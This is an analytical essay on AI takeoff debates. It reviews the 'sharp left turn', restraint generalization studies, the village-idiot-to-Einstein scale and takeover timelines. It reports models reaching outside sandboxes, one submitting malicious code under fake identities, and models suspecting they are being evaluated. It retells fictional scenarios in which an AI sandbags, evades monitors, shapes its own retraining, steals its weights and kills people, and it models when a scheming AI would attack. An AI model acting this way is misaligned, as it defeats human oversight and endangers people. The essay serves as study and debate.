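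He did list some things that could change his mind. A proper technical understanding of intelligence might undermine his argument. Seeing AIs pass certain levels of ability without a sharp left turn might too, although he could only say he hoped to recognize those levels when he saw them. A full superintelligence without a turn would certainly convince him, but too late to affect his priorities.

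The theory is therefore falsifiable in principle, but it yields few predictions that anyone can check in time. Naming the excluded evidence beforehand is much better than naming it afterwards, but Soares's essay gives no way to tell whether an AI that proves difficult theorems has passed one of the levels he had in mind. A list of specific abilities would have made his view far easier to test.

If a model's good behaviour before the turn is weak evidence about what happens afterwards, so is its bad behaviour. Anyone who accepts Soares's answer therefore can't dismiss the successes of current models and then cite their misconduct as confirmation.

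### Do trained restraints hold?

Researchers can't yet test an AI that has gone through a sharp left turn, but they can measure how far good behaviour generalizes in present models. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) added a small amount of training on traits such as honesty and openness to correction to a model's usual training. They compared this model with one that had the same amount of training without the addition. The model trained on these traits did better on 44 of 53 benchmarks, including tests of deception and cheating.

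When the researchers used only conversations about health for the extra training, the model's behaviour also improved in unrelated areas. The training made it harder to push a model into bad behaviour with hostile prompts or by training it further on bad medical advice. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that such training only ever teaches a narrow habit. However, the researchers tested the models at roughly their existing level of ability, so they did not find out whether the traits would survive a large increase in ability.

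Another OpenAI experiment, *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026), was less encouraging. Researchers trained one copy of a model on 230,000 invented documents about AIs that behave well and a second copy on documents about AIs that behave badly, then trained both to reason through mathematics and programming problems. On questions similar to the documents, the copy trained on examples of good behavior behaved better. In more realistic conversations the difference mostly vanished, and when the models acted as agents, neither copy's average score differed significantly from that of a model trained without such documents.

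Some of this fits Soares's picture, since the lessons from the documents were shallow and later training largely overrode them. But the models' alignment scores improved during that training on all but one of the conversational tests, even though none of it was safety training. At least in a fairly small reasoning model, becoming more capable did not make behaviour worse.

Anthropic's models allow a more direct comparison of a less capable model with a more capable one. The company tests them in weakened versions of a sandbox, an isolated computer environment that limits what an AI can reach. In these tests, something outside the sandbox would help the model finish its task. Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, while its successor Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1%, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting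 and less sandbox-breaking behavior*. The newer model was also much better at finding security flaws. An engineer at Mozilla, which makes Firefox, said it had roughly doubled the results of Mythos 5.1.

If greater ability always eroded restraint, the rate should have gone up. But the 3.1% does not mean that the newer model nearly always stays inside the sandbox. O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026) report in *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* that recent Claude models still leave the sandbox in roughly 20% to 33% of cases, though they misbehave there much less often than their predecessors did. Simple measures, including describing the sandbox and its rules to the model, cut how often models reached outside by up to 96%. This suggests that some models were unsure of the rules rather than determined to break them.

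A bigger difficulty is that the newer model may have known it was being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, found that in 96% of cases a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. The model may not have believed this, and believing it might not have changed its behaviour. But if suspicion does improve its behaviour, the sandbox results could be misleading.

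AISI's figure comes from a different test, but if the same share applied in the sandbox, the model would suspect a test in 960 of 1,000 runs and suspect nothing in the other 40. At a misconduct rate of 3.1%, it would misbehave in 31 of the 1,000. If those 31 were spread evenly, it would misbehave about 3% of the time whether or not it suspected a test. If they were all among the 40 unsuspecting runs, it would misbehave more than three quarters of the time when it didn't suspect a test, far above Mythos 5's overall rate. There is no evidence for that extreme case, but it is consistent with the overall figure.

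Yudkowsky described this kind of ambiguity to Tallinn in 2021. He imagined an AI that at first plots openly, then works out that its operators are reacting to what it does and starts to hide its plans. The operators see the plotting stop and credit their latest training. He thought open plotting would probably come before concealment, which would give people some warning. He also expected concealment to come earlier in AIs trained to predict human writing, because so much of that writing is about people working out what others think.

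A drop from 39% to 3.1% could reflect better motives or greater caution. The earlier problem was real. During an AISI evaluation in July 2026, Mythos 5 used fake identities to submit malicious code on GitHub, a public site where programmers share software. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Anthropic called this behaviour severe. The model's restraints failed without a sharp left turn. But people noticed the failure, and within four months Anthropic had released a model that did much better in its tests. That counts against the claim that people will be unable to step in, at least while models' misconduct is still easy to see.

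Comparing runs where a model mentions a possible test with runs where it doesn't would be more informative than the overall rate. However, a model might suspect a test without writing that down. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, so this comparison may be harder to make with the next generation of models.

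## Is the range of human intelligence as narrow as claimed?

People can learn from an AI's misbehaviour only while they can still stop it, and how long they can do so depends partly on how long AI stays near human ability. In the 2000s, Yudkowsky and others expected that period to be very short. One reason was Yudkowsky's scale of intelligence, which puts the village idiot and Einstein almost side by side.

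### What the scale claims

In *My Childhood Role Model*, the 2008 post that explains the scale, Yudkowsky measured distance by the design of the brain. He wrote that by this measure, Einstein is so close to the village idiot that a chimpanzee couldn't tell them apart. When he showed the diagram at a conference in 2006, Douglas Hofstadter, the creator of Copycat, objected that Einstein should be far to the right. Yudkowsky was speechless. He had read science fiction since childhood and reserved the right end for things like a Jupiter Brain, a computer the size of a planet. He admitted that reasoning from fiction is a fallacy, but thought that reading science fiction had helped him see past the human scale.

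Yudkowsky's post gave no figure for how long AI would take to get from the village idiot to Einstein. The diagram's main point, that human ability is nowhere near the limit, doesn't depend on one. *Plenty of room above us*, a 2011 essay, calls human ability "a narrow, accidental, temporary marker" set by constraints such as slow neurons and the size of skull that fits through a primate's birth canal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the comparison in *Superintelligence* (2014), which brought many of these ideas to a wider audience. *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015) explains that Bostrom wanted to show how far digital minds might surpass people. He suggested that the village idiot is probably closer to Einstein than Einstein is to a superintelligence.

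Others, including the blogger Scott Alexander in *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017), read Yudkowsky's diagram as a forecast of the shape of AI progress. On this reading, forecasters go wrong by treating the step from an average person to Einstein as about the same size as the step from a mouse to a chimpanzee. Alexander had also illustrated the hard takeoff that Bostrom and others feared with an example in which somebody has a toy AI as smart as a cow on 1 January, and by 1 February it has proved the Riemann hypothesis and started building a ring around the sun.

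A former MIRI employee later recalled understanding Yudkowsky in much the same way, as predicting that AI would go from being almost incapable of intellectual work to being able to overpower humanity within days, weeks or months. The former employee thought many predictions from people around MIRI made sense only on this stronger reading, and wished everyone had been clearer at the time.

The diagram therefore came to stand for both the claim that the human range is a small part of the possible range and the claim that AI will cross the human range quickly. The second claim doesn't follow from the first, though people often treated it as if it did.

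### Width and speed

The time AI spends in the human range depends on how wide the range is and how fast AI is improving:

crossing time = width ÷ speed

In his *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016), Alexander made up an IQ scale on which rats score 10, chimpanzees 30, the village idiot 60, an average person 100 and Einstein 200, though he stressed that real IQ doesn't work this way. The human range, from the village idiot to Einstein, is 140 points. If the best possible mind scored 14,000, that range would be only 1% of the scale, but an AI gaining 20 points a year would still need seven years to cross it, while one gaining 20 points a day would need a week.

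Anyone who expects AI to cross the human range in days therefore needs a separate argument about speed. Yudkowsky argued that an AI improving itself would improve faster and faster. In Brundage's description, Bostrom modeled speed as the effort put into improving an AI divided by the difficulty of improving it, which Bostrom called recalcitrance. If a point inside the human range takes ten times as much work as a point below it, the same level of effort will take ten times as long to gain each one, and a diagram of distances can't show whether the points inside the range are that much harder.

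AI's ability might also multiply by a fixed factor each year instead of rising by a fixed number of points. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an account of a debate from late 2021, Alexander imagines an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. It transforms society in the year it goes from 66 to 200, though it grew at the same rate in earlier years, when nobody noticed. At that rate, an AI would take about thirteen months to go from the village idiot's level to Einstein's, compared with more than five years if it improved by 25% a year.

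With this kind of growth, the ratio between two scores matters more than the difference between them. On Alexander's invented scale, Einstein scores 3.3 times as high as the village idiot, who scores only twice as high as a chimpanzee. The human range would then take longer to cross than the gap between chimpanzees and people, which is the opposite of what Yudkowsky's diagram suggests. An invented scale can't establish which picture is right, but it does show that whether the range counts as narrow depends on the units.

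### Similar brains, different abilities

Yudkowsky chose brain design as his unit, and his argument from genetics gave him good reason to think that all human brains share one design. In *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, Katja Grace (2015) accepts that human brains are very similar but rejects the conclusion. She compares them to a yard full of rocket cars that look nearly identical, though some can do a few hundred miles an hour and others barely crawl. Someone building a first car from scratch might conclude from their similarity that a vehicle that reaches two miles an hour will soon be going very fast.

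Grace thinks that people who struggle with intellectual work may have almost everything a genius has, with something broken. An AI that performs at their level does not already have most of a genius's design. In the same way, a rocket car with a broken fuel tank can be repaired in an afternoon because nearly all the design work for a fast car is done, while getting from the first home-made car to a rocket car might take two centuries. She adds that a dead person's brain also closely resembles a living one, yet AI passed the level of dead people years ago and did not then quickly reach the level of living people.

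Grace also argues that if harmful mutations cause much of the variation in human intelligence, the spread depends on how fast these mutations arise and how fast natural selection removes them. People would then vary about as much whether intelligence was easy or hard to engineer, so the spread would be a poor guide to how hard intelligence is to engineer. She allows for an exception if the harm from one mutation happens to match the difficulty of designing one small improvement, but nobody has shown that it does.

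A reader of the 2008 post pointed out that mice also have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and thought this strengthened Yudkowsky's case because it put even the mouse close to Einstein. It seems more like a reason not to measure intelligence by similarity in brain design, since a mouse and a physicist can be close by that measure despite their very different abilities.

Grace's argument removes a reason to expect AI to cross the human range quickly, but it doesn't imply that the crossing will be slow. Tasks where AI has already gone from the bottom of that range to the top can help show how long it might take.

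### Games and images

AI Impacts (2020), a research project on the future of AI, worked out crossing times for several tasks. The table shows four of them, along with chess. The chess dates run from 1956, when a program at Los Alamos beat a novice at a simplified version of the game, to 1997, when Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov.

| Task | Part of the human range | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Novice to world champion | About 41 years |
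| English draughts | Beginner to superhuman | About 38 years |
| Go | Beginner to superhuman | More than 30 years |
| StarCraft, a video game of strategy | Beginner to high professional | About 20 years |
| Recognizing images | Untrained to trained person | 3 years |

In *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020), AI Impacts puts the first beginner-level program at about 1956 and certainly before 1961, so AI took at least 33 years to cross the human range. These dates are rough, since AI Impacts relied mostly on Wikipedia for the history and found that its accounts disagreed.

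Programs crossed the human range much faster in image recognition than in the board games, but the range measured for images was much narrower. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, a program gets a picture right if the correct label is among its five guesses. According to *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet image classification* (2020), programs took over 14 years to match an untrained person and only three more to match a trained one. An untrained person already recognizes a dog or a teapot without effort, and training mostly adds the ability to use ImageNet's categories.

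None of these crossings took weeks. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (AI Impacts, 2020) reports that AI took from some time before 1987 until 2017 to progress from the level of players ranked 30 kyu, the lowest grade, to that of the top professionals. Defenders of the scale were more impressed by AlphaGo Zero, which started from random moves and crossed the same range in three days. Yudkowsky emphasized it in his 2017 essay for this reason.

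Researchers needed more than thirty years to find a method that worked for Go and to get computers fast enough for it, but the training itself then took three days. There is no reason for progress during training to slow down at the level of a good amateur or a world champion, because human skill plays no part in how the program learns. If general intelligence worked like Go, the world could have weak AIs for decades, and then a single training run could surpass Einstein in three days.

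That would make the diagram a correct forecast, but Go is only one case. Alexander notes that Christiano preferred the example of chess programs, which improved gradually, and that AlphaGo was a jump over earlier Go programs. Draughts and chess are as tidy as Go, so tidiness alone doesn't make programs cross the human range quickly.

### Language models

Language models are a better test than games because they can attempt almost any intellectual task. Like AlphaGo Zero, they can get a long way in a single training run. A LessWrong commenter argued that, unlike AlphaGo Zero, they stop improving this way at about the level of the people whose writing they learn from, and that each further advance needs new research. Ordinary human writing is easy to collect, but nobody has a comparable amount of text showing how geniuses think.

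Another commenter saw no sign of a slowdown, saying that progress after GPT-4 had been at least as fast as before on measures such as the length of the tasks that models can finish. These two views are compatible if each training run is fast and progress between runs is steady. But with steady progress between runs, crossing the human range would still take years.

A reader of Yudkowsky's post used GPT models to estimate how quickly AI would cross these gaps. If GPT-2, from 2019, was roughly at chimpanzee level and GPT-4, from March 2023, was above the village idiot, then models covered the larger gap in about four years. The smaller gap to Einstein should then have taken a year at most, which the reader thought very unlikely. By this measure, the second gap had already taken about as long as the first by December 2026, almost four years after GPT-4. The labels are debatable, particularly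 for GPT-2, since no chimpanzee can write a paragraph.

On some tests, models moved quickly through the upper part of the human range. When Epoch AI released Tier 4, the hardest level of its FrontierMath mathematics benchmark, in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. Fourteen months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Most people would score zero on Tier 4, so it covers only the expert end of the human range, but that is where Yudkowsky's critics would most expect progress to be slow.

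Epoch AI also tested six recent models on tasks from its own research work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) reported that no model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task, though two Anthropic models reached a contractor's level at analyzing a data centre. In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble telling which findings mattered. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

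An Epoch researcher is well above the village idiot in intelligence and presumably some way below Einstein. On this kind of work, the models of late 2026 were still within the human range.

### One scale or many

Oddly, AI could fall short of an ordinary researcher in the same month that it helped prove the Riemann hypothesis. Alexander's example treated that proof and the ring around the sun as signs of the same level of intelligence, but nobody has started building the ring.

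In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue that people should expect such combinations from AI. An AI system may be far better than people at some things and worse at others, and even within one field it may mix brilliant insights with errors that few people would make. They object to placing such a system on a single scale at all, because someone has to list the kinds of task that count, decide how much each one matters and combine the scores. Other weights would be just as reasonable and could give a very different answer.

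Suppose, with invented scores, that an AI gets 98 for mathematics and 65 for running a research project, while a person gets 20 and 90. If both skills count equally, the AI averages 81.5 and the person 55. If mathematics counts for only a tenth, the person is ahead by 83 to 68.3. We therefore can't say which is more intelligent without first choosing how to weight the skills.

The scale works better for people because their abilities tend to go together. Somebody who does well on an IQ test will probably also learn a new job quickly. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that a language model can beat the average person on the same test without having the other abilities that usually come with a high score. Models' abilities also go together to some extent, or an index made from many benchmarks would be useless. But although GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 roughly tie on Epoch's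 index, Astra averaged 65% on Epoch's own work, 17 points lower than Fable.

Yudkowsky had noticed this unevenness by 2021, when he described GPT-3 and MuZero in the debate with Christiano as having "a weirdly shallow kind of generality". In his view, neither was as smart as a chimpanzee, but GPT-3 was better than chimpanzees at a wide range of text problems, and MuZero at many Atari games. He also accepted that AI's path to generality should look at least somewhat different from evolution's, because people were training AI to be general and nothing had done that for apes. GPT-3 is hard to place on his own diagram.

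If there is no single scale of intelligence, there is also no single time at which AI passes humans. Computers passed people at arithmetic many decades ago and at draughts in 1994, but they still haven't passed Epoch's staff at research. The danger from an AI then depends on which abilities it has. In her follow-up comments on *Contra Collier on IABIED*, Collier wrote that it makes no sense to name an IQ at which a system could take over the world. She thinks AIs may outdo human experts over a huge range of ability and still be unable to take over alone. This is less reassuring about an AI that is very good at finding security flaws than about one that is very good only at mathematics, because the first could do a great deal of harm while it was still bad at running an office.

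### Collier's charge and Yudkowsky's concession

In her September 2025 review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, Collier wrote that Yudkowsky had once predicted AI would spend almost no time between the intelligence levels of the village idiot and Einstein. "In fact", she wrote, "we've had plenty of time in the intermediate zone." This was part of her longer argument that their case for catastrophe depends on a sudden jump. Max Harms answered that argument in *Contra Collier on IABIED* but did not address the remark about Einstein.

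In 2025, a Twitter user wrote that the chart with the tiny gap had turned out to be completely wrong. Yudkowsky replied that he had underestimated the distance, "at least partially out of youthful idealism". In his defence, he put the gap at less than 7% of AI's 75-year history, and argued that models had perhaps reached the village idiot's level only with GPT-4o or o1, both from 2024. He added that he had won one of the few clear bets anybody had offered against him on the subject, apparently his bet with Christiano about AI at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Two AI systems reached its gold-medal standard in 2025.

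His reply confused some readers. One LessWrong user called the chart the most obvious example of MIRI being very wrong about AI, and complained that nobody there had publicly acknowledged it. Another objected that the original post was about how much room there was above Einstein's intelligence, and that nothing since had changed that point. The first user agreed and apologized for being sloppy. Yudkowsky then told the first user there was no need to take anything back. He said he had been wrong about how long AI would take to go from seeming like a village idiot to seeming like Einstein, and that he hadn't thought either of them was discussing the room above Einstein.

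That is a clear concession about speed, and his 7% figure shows how the claim about speed differs from the claim that the range is narrow. If AI had progressed at a constant pace over 75 years, a human range that took up 7% of the route so far would have taken about five years to cross. The figure is therefore compatible with a narrow range, but five years is about 260 weeks, roughly a hundred times as long as a crossing of two or three weeks.

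Yudkowsky's forecast of weeks or hours was about an AI that improves itself, but people did most of the work of improving language models. The forecast could still come true for a later AI. However, five years of language models have refuted the broader expectation that we would hardly see AI at human level, whoever was improving it.

Some of his defenders think even this concedes too much. One suggests that language models lack whatever makes people generally intelligent, so they haven't entered the human range yet, and that the chart's prediction will come true when a real AGI arrives. Another asks whether any AI can do a whole job by itself as well as the worst human professionals, and says that if none can, AI has not started to cross the human range. This could be right, and Epoch's results give it some support. But if so, nothing AI has done since 2023 can count as evidence for the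 chart, including the result that won Yudkowsky his bet.

A different defence separates intelligence from knowledge. On this view, companies made up for a model's modest intelligence by teaching it an enormous amount. Performance rises more slowly with added knowledge than with added intelligence, so models move slowly through a range that a better learner would cross quickly. As evidence, one commenter notes that a person improves much more from playing 1,000 games of chess or Go than a program does. Another replies that nobody has tried very hard to make game programs learn from so few games, because a program can easily practise against a copy of itself. The networks are also far smaller than a brain, and larger networks generally need fewer examples. Byrnes's forecast of a brain-like AI relies on a similar distinction, so if he is right, the next kind of AI may cross the range much faster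 than language models have.

One commenter would still call the curve almost vertical if getting from the village idiot to beyond Einstein took ten more years, two theoretical breakthroughs and another slump in AI research. That's true on a graph that starts with the first animals, but the difference between ten years and a week matters to a government that has to write and pass a law.

The diagram has been more accurate about how AIs differ from one another. Yudkowsky thought small adjustments to one design could separate a dunce from a genius. A commenter points out that Meta's Llama 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5 had broadly the same structure and training, and that much of the gap between them came from tweaks. In 2008, this would probably have surprised Hanson more than Yudkowsky, because Hanson expected each kind of work to need its own tools and content.

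The claim that there is a lot of room above Einstein also survives, but mostly because so little has tested it. Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer, told an interviewer in 2015 that AI research might one day hit a wall of growing complexity that also limits human intelligence. He noted that whales and elephants have bigger brains than ours and are not superintelligent. Computers might then end up about as smart as people, with much quicker access to knowledge. AlphaGo Zero is good evidence that there is no such wall at the human level in Go. Draughts, however, has a firm limit. A program passed the best human players in 1994, and by 2007 researchers had worked out perfect play, which leads to a draw, so even a computer the size of a planet could not beat an opponent who makes no mistakes. Science and war are much less limited than draughts, so there is probably far more room above people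 in both, but no AI has yet gone far enough to show how much.

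## How long does takeover take in the scenarios of the 2020s?

AI that takes years to cross the human range could still take over the world in an afternoon. A burglar might spend ten years learning to open safes, wait a month for the owners to go on holiday, and empty the safe in five minutes. Anyone who asks how long the burglary took could get any of those three answers. "Fast takeover" is ambiguous in the same way, so it helps to name the periods separately:

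- The rise is the time AI takes to get from about human level to far above it.
- The wait is the time from when an AI becomes able to take over until its first open attack. It includes secret preparations, such as stealing computing power.
- The seizure is the time from that attack until the AI has control.

In his 2008 debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky expected the rise to take hours to weeks, and the wait and the seizure hardly mattered. Two years earlier, he had guessed that an AI thinking a million times as fast as a person might have its first molecular machines about a week after it learned to predict how proteins fold. He stressed that this was only his own plan, and that an AI with thousands of years' worth of thinking time might find a better one.

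Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) sorts takeoffs by how long they last. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. Bostrom cared about how much people could do in that time. In a slow takeoff they could set up new institutions and try different approaches. In a moderate one they would have to improvise, and in a fast one they might lose before anyone noticed anything odd. Yudkowsky's "weeks" fall between the fast and moderate classes.

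Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff likely but couldn't rule out a slow one, according to *Superintelligence 6*, a set of notes for an online reading group. He expected the effort going into AI to grow quickly after a "crossover", when AI itself starts to supply much of that effort. He also expected improvements to get no harder to find around human level, and perhaps easier. The notes disagree with his argument. Google DeepMind's report of steady progress in 2026, while AI wrote most of its code, is some evidence against his second assumption.

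### Three seconds, or one

In September 2021, Yudkowsky commented on an essay by Christiano about takeoff speeds. The essay described the fast-takeoff view as one where economic growth accelerates from 3% a year to 3,000% without stopping at 30%. Yudkowsky replied that he expected no such boom. His main forecast was that "growth stays at 5%/year and then everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds". The world economy doubles about every fourteen years at 5% annual growth, and would double about every ten weeks at 3,000%.

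The three seconds are a forecast of how long the seizure of power would take, and the rise before it could take any length of time. Yudkowsky expected little economic warning because rules and habits would hold weaker AIs back. He pointed out that people could already design a vaccine in a day, so an AI that did it in an hour would save almost no time. An AI that could drive would still need permission to put cars on the road. He thought economic growth would stay on trend until some AI could get around such obstacles.

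That month he gave a much longer figure for the gap between competitors. In *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, he said that if the leading groups held back, somebody else would kill everyone with an AGI "3 months or 2 years later". He thought the gap could shrink to three months if companies kept publishing their methods until AGI was obviously close.

In *AGI Ruin*, MIRI's 2022 list, Yudkowsky cut the three seconds to one. He wrote that losing to a powerful AI looks at least as deadly as everyone on Earth dying "within the same second". In his example, an AI gets people to unknowingly make its first molecular machines, which multiply, spread around the world and kill at a set time. The one second covers only the deaths. The takeover also includes the time the machines take to spread, which he didn't estimate.

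He didn't put a figure on the rise either, though he thought fast gains were likely. He compared it to human history, in which farming began about 40,000 years into a 50,000-year rise and most technology came in a burst after that. People who had watched only the first 40,000 years would have had little idea of what was coming.

### The story of Sable

Yudkowsky and Soares gave their fullest scenario in the second part of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, as a story about an AI called Sable. According to SuperSummary's study guide, the story begins when a fictional company, Galvanic, finishes training Sable. Sable has a humanlike long-term memory, performs better the more machines it runs on, and reasons in lists of numbers instead of words.

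In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the fictional company Galvanic runs its AI, Sable, on 200,000 chips for sixteen hours overnight to see whether it can solve hard mathematical problems, including the Riemann hypothesis. According to a passage from the book quoted in AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Sable gets through over a trillion lists of numbers that night, and a person would need about 14,000 years to think as much if each list were worth one word.

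After an hour, Sable's way of thinking has changed so much that Galvanic's safety monitors no longer reliably recognize thoughts about escaping. Sable works out that it could achieve more without the company's restraints. It knows Galvanic will train it further on the night's reasoning, so while it solves some of the easier problems, it repeats the thoughts it wants its later copies to have. It could prove the Riemann hypothesis, but it holds back to avoid attention. In the morning the engineers are pleased with the results, and their next round of training builds those thoughts into Sable.

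A few days later, Galvanic releases Sable to corporate customers, and copies of Sable begin to coordinate. They steal Sable's weights and set up a copy that nobody monitors. A seed AI would now have rewritten itself, but Sable can't do this safely. It isn't clever enough to redesign itself by hand, and more training might change its goals, so it has the same alignment problem with its successor that Galvanic had with Sable. Sable instead secretly replaces a smaller model that Galvanic is about to release to the public, and soon its copies are talking to people everywhere.

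The copies spend the next two months gathering money, human helpers, and access to laboratories and robots. After another three months, Sable's main worry is that somebody will build a rival. It sabotages several AI projects but can't reach some military ones, so it has a specialized version of itself design a virus that starts a pandemic. Patients need individual treatments from Sable's copies, and governments devote all the world's AI chips to designing them. Six months into the pandemic, a tenth of humanity is dead and nobody resists handing work to AI any more. A year later the illness returns, and robots begin to replace the people who die.

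About three years after leaving the laboratory, Sable understands its own workings well enough to improve itself without changing its goals. The intelligence explosion described in earlier accounts begins only at this point. Within about a week of starting on molecular engineering, Sable has tiny factories that work better than living cells, and it eventually boils the oceans to cool its power plants.

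How long the takeover takes depends on what counts as control. After about six months, people can no longer manage without Sable, which still needs them for roughly two more years.

Yudkowsky and Soares chose this slow pace deliberately. Harms explains in *Contra Collier on IABIED* that they wanted to show that their main argument doesn't need an AI that can improve itself much. Collier doubts that a story about abilities appearing overnight really avoids a sudden jump. Yudkowsky and Soares call the story "an especially slow and comprehensible scenario" in *Why did you have Sable’s expansion phase go that way?* on the book's website. They think that Galvanic could plausibly have told Sable to improve itself as much as possible, and that the story would then have gone straight from the overnight run to superintelligence. So they still consider the fast rise of 2008 possible, but they no longer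 need it for the AI to win.

Some of Sable's unusual features also matter less than they seem to. AI in Context retold the story in a video with an AI more like today's language models. That AI reasons in words and runs as many separate copies, and the team still considered the scenario risky.

### "AI 2027"

*AI 2027*, another detailed scenario, came out in the same year as the book. Former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo led the team that wrote it, which did not include the people who made the claims of the 2000s. *AI 2027* describes a company whose models do more and more of its research. During 2027, the models advance within months from outperforming the best human programmers to superintelligence. One model, Agent-4, begins to undermine its makers' oversight and prepares to shape its successor, Agent-5.

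In this scenario, AI advances through self-improvement, as in the claims of 2008, but it does so by training new models instead of editing code. Harms uses the scenario to argue that an intelligence explosion can grow out of steady, predictable progress. In the worse of the scenario's two endings, the American AI and its Chinese rival make a deal, and people willingly hand over much of the economy and the armed forces to AI. The AI doesn't attack until 2030, when it kills most people within hours.

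The AGI forecast behind AI 2027 changed before publication. One author explained that he had originally chosen 2027 because it was his median estimate, but more evidence pushed the median to 2028, leaving 2027 as only his single most likely year. The team considered moving the whole story back a year, but decided that this would take a lot of work without changing any of the implications. The revision delays the expected start of the intelligence explosion, which could still be over in months.

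### Which periods grew longer

| Scenario | Rise | Wait | Seizure | Role of self-improvement | Number of AIs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson and Yudkowsky's debate, 2008 (Yudkowsky's side) | Hours to weeks | Perhaps a week | No figure | Drives the rise | One |
| Yudkowsky, 2021 | No figure | Until the AI can hide completely | 3 seconds | One possible cause of the rise | One, with others 3 months to 2 years behind |
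| MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, 2022 | Fast, but no figure | Until the AI expects to win | 1 second | One possible cause of the rise | One or several |
| Sable, 2025 | About 3 years, with most of the gain at the end | About 5 months | About 6 months | None until the AI has control | Many copies of one AI |
| *AI 2027*, 2025 | Less than a year | More than 2 years | Hours | Drives the rise | Two leading AIs that cooperate |

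Both scenarios from 2025 have a moderate takeoff in Bostrom's terms, whereas Yudkowsky had predicted a fast or nearly fast one. The wait before the final attack, which used to be a detail, is now a stage lasting months or years. The attack itself is still short in every scenario except the story of Sable.

Takeover takes longer in these scenarios than in earlier ones partly because the AI is less powerful when it turns against people. A superintelligence that can invent molecular machines in a week doesn't need human help. Sable isn't a superintelligence when it escapes, so it has to work through banks, laboratories and human helpers, which takes time. *AI 2027* has a superintelligence by 2028, but even that AI needs factories and robots before it can do without people.

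### Why a slow rise can end in a sudden strike

An AI's chance of succeeding at a takeover could grow smoothly while its behaviour changed suddenly. In his 2021 comments on Christiano's essay, Yudkowsky compared an AI that could hide 95% of its activity with one that could hide all of it. Only the second would act, because the first would be caught by its makers. He thought the two might be as little as two hours apart. He also pointed out that terrorists didn't have to kill 100 people with one small plane before killing 3,000 with four large ones on 11 September 2001.

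Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI's chance of a successful takeover starts at zero and rises by five percentage points a month, that its makers have a 2% chance of replacing it in any given month, and that it treats losing and being replaced as equally bad. Even when its chance of winning is 90%, it does better to wait. A month later it would have a 98% chance of still running and, if so, a 95% chance of winning, which comes to about 93% overall. It therefore behaves well for twenty months and attacks only when it is certain to win.

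If the monthly chance of replacement is 10% instead, the AI would stop waiting and attack once its chance of success reached about 45%. Companies that replace their models every few months might therefore face clumsy early attacks, which would be dangerous but would also warn everyone. That warning mostly disappears if an AI expects its successor to share its goals, as Agent-4 tries to arrange in *AI 2027*, because it would then lose much less by being replaced and have less reason to attack early.

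A rise lasting decades could end the same way. In *Why did you pick this setup?*, also on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares sketch a future with no breakthroughs. AI gradually spreads through the economy and often does things nobody quite asked for, but people find workarounds. Life is mostly fine until "some Tuesday" when the AIs would succeed in pushing humanity aside if they tried.

That version needs many AIs to cooperate. The book also mentions thousands of AIs waiting for the day when an attack would succeed (quoted in *Contra Collier on IABIED*). In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky expected twenty superintelligences to cooperate with one another but not with humanity. But a secret is harder to keep when more AIs know it. If each of a hundred AIs independently had a 2% chance of revealing the plan in a year, the chance that at least one did would be 87%. Copies of a single model would be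 less independent, so an attack by copies, like Sable's, is easier to keep secret than one by a hundred AIs from different makers.

### Experiments that take time

Computers need electricity, spare parts and people to repair them. AI Impacts' *A TAI which kills all humans might* (TAI means transformative AI) points out that if everyone suddenly died, the AI would probably doom itself too. This is a serious problem for the one-second strike, unless the AI already has machines that can do everything people do for it. Yudkowsky's molecular machines would solve this, if an AI could build them quickly. Sable solves it by keeping enough people alive until the robots are ready, which is a large part of why its takeover takes so long.

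Biology is another obstacle, because cells grow at their own pace and are hard to predict. Asimov Press' *Levers for Biological Progress* gives the example of moving a gene from a plant into a bacterium. Nobody really knows whether the bacterium will make a working protein until somebody tries it in a laboratory, so an AI would have to wait for the result however fast it could think.

It is also unclear whether an AI could soon build the machines in Yudkowsky's example. The essay *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, written with help from Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, examines whether they are a dead end. In 2021, Yudkowsky answered such doubts by citing *Nanosystems*, a 1992 book in which the engineer Eric Drexler calculates what molecular machines could do. He said that he had seen no persuasive objection to it in almost thirty years. But calculations showing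 that a machine is physically possible don't show how long it would take to build.

Protein folding is a better example for Yudkowsky. In 2008 he predicted that a superintelligence could work out the shapes of proteins, and some critics asked how he could know. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which is far from superintelligent, later did it. He was right, and his critics had underestimated how much computing could do. However, AlphaFold 2 learned from a very large collection of protein shapes that experimenters had worked out over decades, so most of the slow laboratory work was done before it started.

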